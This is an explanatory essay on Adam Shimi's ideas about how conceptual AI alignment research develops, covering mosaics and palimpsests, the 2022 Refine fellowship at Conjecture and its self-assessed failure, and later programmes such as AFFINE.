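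Leventov and Shimi therefore wanted variety for different reasons. Shimi expected researchers to discard most proposals and keep what they had learned from them, while Leventov wanted engineers to apply all the chosen theories to the same AI. By his figures, an eighth theory would add almost nothing, but only if the theories miss different things. He thought it very unlikely that they would all miss the same thing, but gave little support for this. Eliciting Latent Knowledge looks like a counterexample, since a better account of what people value does not reveal whether a model is honestly reporting what it knows.

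Leventov's second criterion is also doubtful. Wentworth imagined the head of an AI lab who wants to win the race to AGI, meets two safety thinkers, and adopts the views of the one whose model can be stretched to permit racing. If labs choose theories like that, their choices are weak evidence of which theories are good. Leventov would answer on practical grounds that labs are more likely to use an approach that already has momentum.

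A director of the training programme, replying under the open letter, disagreed with Shimi less than Leventov did and saw some chance that alignment would need radically new paradigms. The director worried that safe AI would lose out to unsafe competitors without a fundamentally new design, and Leventov put the chance of this at about 10%. Given what is at stake, that seems enough to justify keeping some people on new approaches. Leventov has a stronger case about where most of the effort should go, because he was assuming short timelines and a new idea takes a long time to become working software.

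### From Galenson's painters to mosaics and palimpsests

Shimi's other essay of July 2022 considers how research approaches develop, which a count of approaches leaves out. It starts from *Old Masters and Young Geniuses* by the economist David Galenson, who had noticed that art historians and buyers tend to value either a painter's early work or the late work. He inferred that there are two kinds of innovator. Conceptual innovators, such as Picasso, start with a clear idea and plan extensively before carrying it out, and they often do their most important work young. Experimental innovators, such as Cézanne, start with vague aims and proceed by trial and error, so their best work comes late. Galenson extended the distinction to scientists, with Einstein as a conceptual innovator and Darwin as an experimental one. ("Conceptual" here is unrelated to conceptual alignment research.)

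Shimi found Galenson's distinction hard to apply to alignment. The contrast between painting ideas and painting visual sensations means little for mathematicians. Galenson judged how much painters planned by evidence such as preparatory drawings, but nearly all researchers do some preparation, and their readers rarely see it. Galenson also classified people, who seldom fit one type. Shimi could not place himself, because he is abstract like a conceptual innovator and full of doubt like an experimental one. He kept the contrast between confident structure and hesitant iteration, but applied it to the work instead of the person.

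Shimi uses "mosaic" for a set of research works that fit a simple, explicit structure laid down in advance, so that new pieces build on earlier ones. In what he calls a "palimpsest", the author starts without a clear plan and keeps revising the first attempt to capture an intuition they cannot yet state properly. The name comes from manuscripts that medieval monks scraped and wrote over.

Shimi's clearest example of a mosaic was the Sequences, a long series of essays by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky that build on one another and present a consistent worldview. His main example of a palimpsest was the work of Paul Christiano, who keeps returning to the same topics and correcting something in the previous version. Shimi thought this was one reason people find Christiano hard to read, since a post may fix a detail that matters only to readers who have absorbed the earlier ones. He put Vanessa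 Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism in between, because most of its results fit one mathematical structure but many seem to have been unplanned.

Galenson could compare auction prices and textbook mentions with an artist's age, but Shimi, who classified works instead of people, had no such data. His shift to works was also incomplete, since he noted that his mosaics were mostly specific works, while his palimpsests were harder to separate from everything their authors had written.

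Shimi first listed Steven Byrnes on the mosaic side, but Byrnes objected in the comments. He said he had been rewriting the same ideas about neuroscience and AGI since he first became interested in them, making fewer mistakes each time, and pointed to an early post as a confused draft of ideas he was still revising. Shimi agreed and moved him to the palimpsest side. He had gone by how explicit and orderly Byrnes's agenda looked, and now thought Byrnes was unusually good at giving each iteration a clear structure. So work can look like a mosaic to a reader even when its author sees it as a palimpsest. Shimi had faulted Galenson for relying on a process outsiders cannot see, yet he needed Byrnes to describe his process before he could classify the work. The categories are too loose for sorting researchers, though they may still help a reader decide what sort of criticism a piece of writing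 needs.

### A bias towards mosaics

Shimi thought that he and the people around him favoured mosaics because a mosaic gives readers a neat way to see the world, while a palimpsest offers half-finished arguments. He thought this preference made researchers who work by iteration anxious and less willing to publish. When they did publish, commenters attacked their drafts for lacking a complete structure. This did the most harm to new ideas, which are almost never well organised at first.

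The bias also hurt mosaic writers, who in his view got little useful criticism. Readers who spend the time to understand a mosaic may absorb its assumptions until they no longer notice them. Others know it too superficially to comment in detail, or find one assumption so absurd that they reject the whole. This complicates the idea that the most useful mistakes are definite ones. A single precise claim is easy to attack, but a large, coherent worldview can be just as definite and still divide readers into those who adopt it and those who dismiss it.

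Shimi bases all this on personal impression. He thought that exploratory posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum got fewer votes and comments, but he did not check the counts, which both sites display. His footnotes contain two exceptions. Christiano, his leading example of a palimpsest writer, was widely read and highly rated, and much alignment research had grown out of productive disagreement with Yudkowsky, his leading example of a mosaic writer.

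Shimi had stronger evidence about his own work. He admired other people's mosaics, sometimes jealously, but had worn himself out on grand, structured projects only to find that the pieces did not fit. The ideas his colleagues used, including productive mistakes and epistemological vigilance, had all come from repeated revision. He admitted that he had urged others to make productive mistakes while trying not to make any himself.

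Shimi wanted researchers to keep making mosaics, which let them explore a promising set of assumptions thoroughly, while palimpsests let them question those assumptions. Mosaics oversimplify, so someone has to point out the complexity they leave out. Palimpsests drift into details and tangents, so researchers working on them need regular reminders of a concrete application. Palimpsests also take time, which worried Shimi because Galenson's experimental innovators peak late and he did not expect alignment researchers to have whole careers in which to do their work. He left open what mix of the two a field should aim for, especially when it can support only a few people, and noted that the question applied directly to Refine.

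## Refine: the attempt to produce new research directions

In April 2022, Shimi announced Refine, a three-month paid fellowship at Conjecture for people who wanted to become independent conceptual researchers. It gave him a chance to try out his ideas about research in practice. Each fellow would look for a "research bet", an idea promising enough to try for a few months, and Shimi would help them find money to continue. Fellows would not have to work on Conjecture's agenda or on Shimi's own ideas.

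In July, Shimi explained Refine's design in Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022). He thought newcomers rarely developed new approaches because most of them learned the field from an established researcher. They gained a lot from this, but they also absorbed their mentor's assumptions about what the problem consists of. Others never started because they believed they had to read the whole literature, master mathematics and philosophy, or have a background in machine learning. Those who started alone got almost no feedback, since the Alignment Forum offered little even to established researchers and newcomers didn't know anyone to ask.

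Shimi tried to limit inherited commitments by mentoring participants himself, as a generalist. He hoped that someone who saw both value and problems in almost every approach would pass on fewer assumptions than a specialist supervising work on their own topic. This also saved the few established conceptual researchers time.

Shimi dealt with the entry requirements by changing what he selected for. His first criterion was being "relentlessly resourceful", Paul Graham's phrase for startup founders who keep trying new things when they can't tell how hard an obstacle is. Access to unusual ideas came second and understanding of alignment third. He thought experience in the field was helpful, but that it could also narrow the range of ideas that seemed to make sense.

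The programme began with two weeks of teaching. Participants had already read posts by Critch, Wentworth, Hubinger, Christiano and Soares that present different views of alignment. They spent the first week on the history and philosophy of science, including productive mistakes, epistemological vigilance, pluralism, and mosaics and palimpsests. In the second week, they studied a map of conceptual research and "unbounded atomic optimization", Shimi's abstract account of what makes alignment hard.

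Feedback took up the other ten weeks. A participant developed an idea, then discussed with Shimi what it assumed, where it failed and what was interesting about the mistake. If they saw no good way to improve the idea, or decided that it didn't matter for alignment, the participant wrote it up in a document others could learn from and started on something else. Otherwise, the participant pursued the questions the discussion had raised.

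Shimi worried that constant judgment would wear people down, especially in work that may show no results for years. He decided to evaluate applicants during selection and the programme after it ended, and to concentrate on helping participants in between.

### Shapes of mind

Shimi explained what he meant by unusual thinkers in an August essay, written for the day participants began publishing blog posts. A "shape of mind" is a cluster of similar operationalizations, or simplified views of a problem, that one person tends to favour. Education is the most obvious source. Wentworth tackles problems like a statistical physicist and Christiano like a theoretical computer scientist, so they notice different things. Deep knowledge of a subject also matters, and so does life outside research, because people more easily spot a hidden assumption that makes no sense where they come from.

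Shimi used this idea to distinguish Refine from SERI MATS, a training programme that pairs each participant with an established researcher, a model he called an "accelerated PhD". He thought MATS mainly looked for people who thought somewhat like its mentors, while keeping enough variety for useful disagreement. PIBBSS, a fellowship that brings researchers from other disciplines into alignment, started from the kinds of thinking that alignment researchers expected to find useful. Refine was supposed to find people who thought unlike anyone in conceptual alignment, though Shimi was glad to have all three programmes.

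One reader asked whether some kinds of mind had little to offer. Another noted that field-builders have a reason not to discourage even weak candidates, since any of them might get lucky. Investors encourage startup founders in the same way, without believing that starting a company is the best option for each of them. The essay explains why an unusual background might help, but gives no way to tell in advance which ones will.

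Readers of the April announcement had raised a more practical problem. One thought that the necessary intelligence and drive were rare and largely fixed early in life. Most people with both would be in profitable careers by the time they left university, this reader argued, so Refine should recruit young people who were already remarkably successful. Another recalled research suggesting that skills seldom transfer between fields except in people who have mastered one. If that is right, a programme like Refine should look for accomplished experts from other fields, who are harder to attract to a three-month fellowship than people already interested in alignment.

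### The cohort

Refine ran from August to October 2022, first in France for administrative reasons and then at Conjecture's offices in London. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker in the effective altruism movement, funded it. The five participants were Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Paul Bricman. Four came from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia. Two already knew the field well, two had thought a lot about alignment on their own, and one was fairly new to it. Byrnes, Kosoy, Hubinger, Wentworth and Ramana Kumar, all established researchers, agreed to look at the work of at least a few participants and say whether it excited them.

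Bricman, a Refine participant, used the idea of productive mistakes in his first post. He borrowed the term "steelmining" from Leake and defined it as deliberately looking for the productive mistakes that a research direction hints at. He planned to explore about a dozen themes connecting the alignment of present-day machine learning systems to other disciplines. He thought time might be short, so he wanted to scan many areas quickly and reuse existing work from other fields.

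One theme, "memetic colonies", used argumentation theory to treat a language model as a Petri dish for belief systems. Each belief system would have to stay consistent while undermining the others, and researchers might use the process to work out where a set of beliefs leads. In another theme, Bricman imagined prompts as resonance chambers that amplify some of a model's internal dynamics and dampen others. If the analogy held, researchers could design prompts that filter out the misaligned parts. He compared ideas to athletes who get stronger under stress, and asked readers for hard questions instead of encouragement.

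These are quick sketches, and whether they were productive depends on whether anyone could make an analogy precise enough to fail. Bricman later made more specific proposals. The AI Alignment Forum's *Refine* page lists his posts on benchmarking alignment proposals against risk scenarios and on tying a model's internal representations to human ones. Chin asked what would follow from treating AI safety as an ordinary engineering safety problem, and wrote a guide for newcomers. Gietelink Oldenziel published a post called "All the posts I will never write" and later one presenting the short pieces he had written.

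### Zero out of five

Shimi assessed the programme in November in *What I Learned Running Refine* (Shimi, 2022). He wrote that it had aimed to produce conceptual researchers with "their own radically different agendas", such as Wentworth, Christiano, Kosoy, Hubinger and Byrnes. He scored it 0 out of 5 on that aim. Two participants were pursuing their own research bets, but these were not radically different from established approaches. Of the other three, one was still working on a bet, one had found a neglected opportunity in field-building, and one wanted to learn more before working directly on alignment.

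This standard was stricter than the one in the April announcement, which was to produce new research bets worth about six more months of work. By the April standard, the two participants with bets look like at least partial successes. Developing your own bet in three months is much easier than developing an agenda comparable to Christiano's, which took years.

Shimi was happy with much else. The participants had published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, some of which excited him. They had become more productive and met many researchers. In a final survey, all five said they would highly recommend Refine and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. He expected most or all of them to make relevant contributions.

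The survey is weak evidence because its five respondents were comparing a programme that had paid and housed them with an alternative they never experienced. Shimi also reported that several alignment researchers thought the participants had a deep understanding of the problem by the end. In a footnote, he added that some participants had already been working on alignment and that some of the feedback was negative. He gave extra weight to the praise because people in the field are usually critical. That may be reasonable, but he did not publish the individual assessments, so readers can't tell how the five researchers judged any particular work.

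He blamed the score on not having aimed hard enough at the target, beginning with recruitment. He had advertised on websites and in chat groups used by effective altruists and by rationalists, the community around LessWrong, where he was unlikely to find a linguist or a sociologist. In April he had quoted a professional juggler whose secret was to ignore other jugglers and take moves from ballet, geese and a paper-punching machine, but his own advertising went mostly to people already close to alignment. Shimi noted that every training programme he knew of had this problem, and that even PIBBSS, with a more diverse group, had struggled with the social sciences.

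He had also selected participants too loosely. In hindsight, he would have looked for people who were eager to start conceptual alignment work at once, could bear the emotional and financial strain of independent research, generated their own ideas, and could make mistakes and learn from them. Most of the cohort were strong in these traits, but everyone needed to improve on at least one.

The programme had consisted mostly of discussions of unbounded atomic optimization and epistemological vigilance, and feedback on ideas. Shimi now thought it should have started with explicit exercises, a determined effort to find holes in models of alignment, and a broad tour of current research. Participants would have needed less help connecting their ideas to alignment if they had had a detailed model of the problem from the start. In April he had planned a month of this kind of groundwork, but by July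 the plan had shrunk to two weeks.

This last remedy conflicts with the reason for Refine. Shimi had kept the teaching short and ranked knowledge of alignment last among his criteria because he feared that newcomers would absorb the field's assumptions. A broad tour of existing research may help people avoid old mistakes, but it also teaches them the existing ways of seeing the problem. He did not say how he would balance these two effects.

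### A short test with five people

Chance alone could explain a score of zero. Suppose each participant had an independent one in five chance of developing a radically new agenda, which would be an extraordinary success rate. The programme would still score zero about a third of the time, and with a one in ten chance each, nearly 60% of the time. The result therefore counts against the idea that three months of this training reliably produces such people, but it is weak evidence about whether the training made participants more likely to develop new agendas eventually.

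Refine also had no comparison group. A commenter on the retrospective asked whether SERI MATS or similar programmes had statistics on how many conceptual researchers they produced, and Shimi knew of none. Without such figures, nobody can say whether these five people would have done better in an apprenticeship, or just as well with a stipend and no programme.

The homogeneous recruitment makes it even harder to draw conclusions about pluralism. Shimi had argued that people with unfamiliar ways of thinking would find evidence that existing researchers missed, but the cohort hardly tested this claim because he recruited it from the communities that had supplied most of those researchers.

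The schedule may also help explain the lack of radical agendas, though this is an inference and Shimi does not raise it. A single mentor taught the first two weeks largely from his own essays, then gave feedback on nearly everything for ten more. Participants may have picked up his commitments as an apprentice picks up a specialist's. Most of the essays are about how to do research, not what alignment consists of, and the reading list included five other researchers. But unbounded atomic optimization is a claim about the nature of the problem, and Shimi reported spending much of the programme on it. A second generalist who disagreed with him would have been a simple safeguard against this influence.

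### Shimi's change of mind

Shimi also came to doubt that he had chosen the right goal. New researchers and new directions are useful only if they help solve alignment, and he had become suspicious of such indirect goals. He thought that producing new researchers and directions left the hardest question, what concretely needs to be done, to the next generation. That could be a good investment if there were plenty of time, and it might make sense for someone with no ideas of their own. But Shimi thought his epistemology team gave him an angle on the problem that almost nobody else was pursuing, and he considered himself a worse field-builder than nearly all the others he knew.

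He planned no further cohorts. He explained in the comments that circumstances had also changed since he conceived Refine. At that time, people outside the United States had no programme they could join in person, and no programme spent much time on conceptual alignment. By November 2022, he thought MATS, PIBBSS and others were filling both gaps.

These reasons are mostly about the best use of Shimi's time, and he could have reached the same conclusion even if Refine had scored two out of five. But they also raise a problem for his larger argument, because a field that supports many approaches in the hope that some will be fruitful leaves other people to decide what to do. Shimi had a plan he believed in, but someone without one would have less reason to give up on field-building.

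A commenter asked whether someone should now build a "Refine 2.0". Shimi said he expected MATS to cover most of the need except, mainly, reaching very different kinds of people, which PIBBSS might manage. He had given the MATS organisers his ideas about productive mistakes and a short reading list on the history of science, and expected them to use these in a future programme. Another commenter, who had attended the MATS pilot in 2021–22, remembered it as more open-ended than later rounds, with more emphasis on diversity. So the contrast Shimi drew between Refine and MATS fits the later MATS better than the MATS that existed when he began thinking about these problems.

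### Later verdicts

In June 2023 two anonymous critics published a long attack on Conjecture's research and management. They mentioned Refine briefly, and their judgment that it had apparently not achieved its goals relied on Shimi's own retrospective, so it adds no independent evidence. But their general advice conflicted with Refine's premises, because they thought independent research suited few people and urged Conjecture to seek more experienced mentors. Conjecture's reply did not discuss Refine. It called the critique a "hit piece" that attacked outdated strategies, but agreed that Conjecture's research output had been weak.

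The discussion that followed is more useful for judging Refine. One commenter objected to criticising a lab for its early output if it was pursuing rare, big successes, since such a lab will have little to show until it finds something important. Another replied that funders still need positive reasons to expect a success. The critics added that $10 million and about twenty staff was a lot to spend on speculation. Refine risked far less, with five people on advertised stipends of about $3,000 a month, plus travel and housing. A lack of big successes is therefore easier to excuse in Refine's case, but a second cohort would still have needed some sign that the first was making progress towards one.

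Joe Collman, an alignment researcher, wrote in May 2024 that it was "a bit harsh" of Shimi to judge his own programme only by whether it produced genuinely new directions, in a comment collected in *All of Joe Collman's Comments + Replies*. He thought even a programme that did everything right would rarely produce one, and expected variations on existing approaches to be the most common kind of success. He agreed that three months was clearly too short, but thought anyone running a much longer programme would have to meet a high standard to avoid holding participants back.

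Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who had researched alignment at MIRI for about seven years, proposed a different test in reply. He would ask established researchers whether participants seemed well on the way to developing promising new directions. Signs of this would include being resourceful, being good at both producing and discarding ideas, and not avoiding the hard parts of the problem. This seems a better measure for a three-month programme, and Shimi had lined up people to apply something like it. But experts may not recognise a promising direction unlike their own, a difficulty that also arose in Ngo's dispute with Shimi.

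### After Refine

Leake went on to found a research organisation, which she announced in *Orthogonal* (Leake). It aimed to write a mathematically precise goal that would lead to a good world if an AI pursued it, and then to design an AI that takes such a goal as its input. Orthogonal described its field as agent foundations, the mathematical study of goal-directed systems long associated with MIRI, and largely shared MIRI's view of the risks. It had its own proposal but worked within an established tradition. Shimi never specified how much of that tradition a new agenda has to reject to count as "radically different", so it is unclear whether Orthogonal's would qualify.

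In 2026 Linsefors, who has run AI Safety Camp and other events, was an adviser and then a mentor to AFFINE, a month-long seminar with an aim close to Refine's. According to Manifund's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026), its organisers wanted more people able to make serious attempts at the core problem. They scheduled it for 28 April to 28 May at a chateau in the Czech countryside, and about thirty people took part.

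The organisers set their expectations much lower than Shimi had. They did not expect new research within the month, and thought it very likely that even a year-long fellowship afterwards would produce no clearly promising results. They would be disappointed, though, if they failed to produce people who deeply understood the problem. Instead of relying on one generalist, they had participants study a topic until they could teach it to each other, with a range of mentors available. Linsefors supported the plan after a call with one of the organisers but was less keen on the written version, which put participants into fixed small groups. She thought that was a mistake for this kind of programme.

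Benson-Tilsen urged funders to pay for the full year as well, because learning to approach alignment probably takes several years and a single month might be wasted without further support. Another commenter on Manifund, Johannes Mayer, doubted that the organisers knew how to teach the necessary skills. When he had tried to teach them, people avoided the problem by turning to something with a clearer path, such as linear algebra or other researchers' work. Mateusz Bagiński, who designed the programme, answered that they intended to teach those skills but expected most people not to acquire them.

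The organisers found it hard to free participants from the pressure to produce. Participants doubted that their output would go unjudged and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted, until the organisers told them plainly to do ambitious theory and not to expect significant progress in a month. Participants later rated their willingness to recommend the seminar at 9.1 out of 10, though the organisers warned against taking this figure too seriously. The organisers have scheduled a second seminar for January 2027 and want to add a longer fellowship, according to Manifund.
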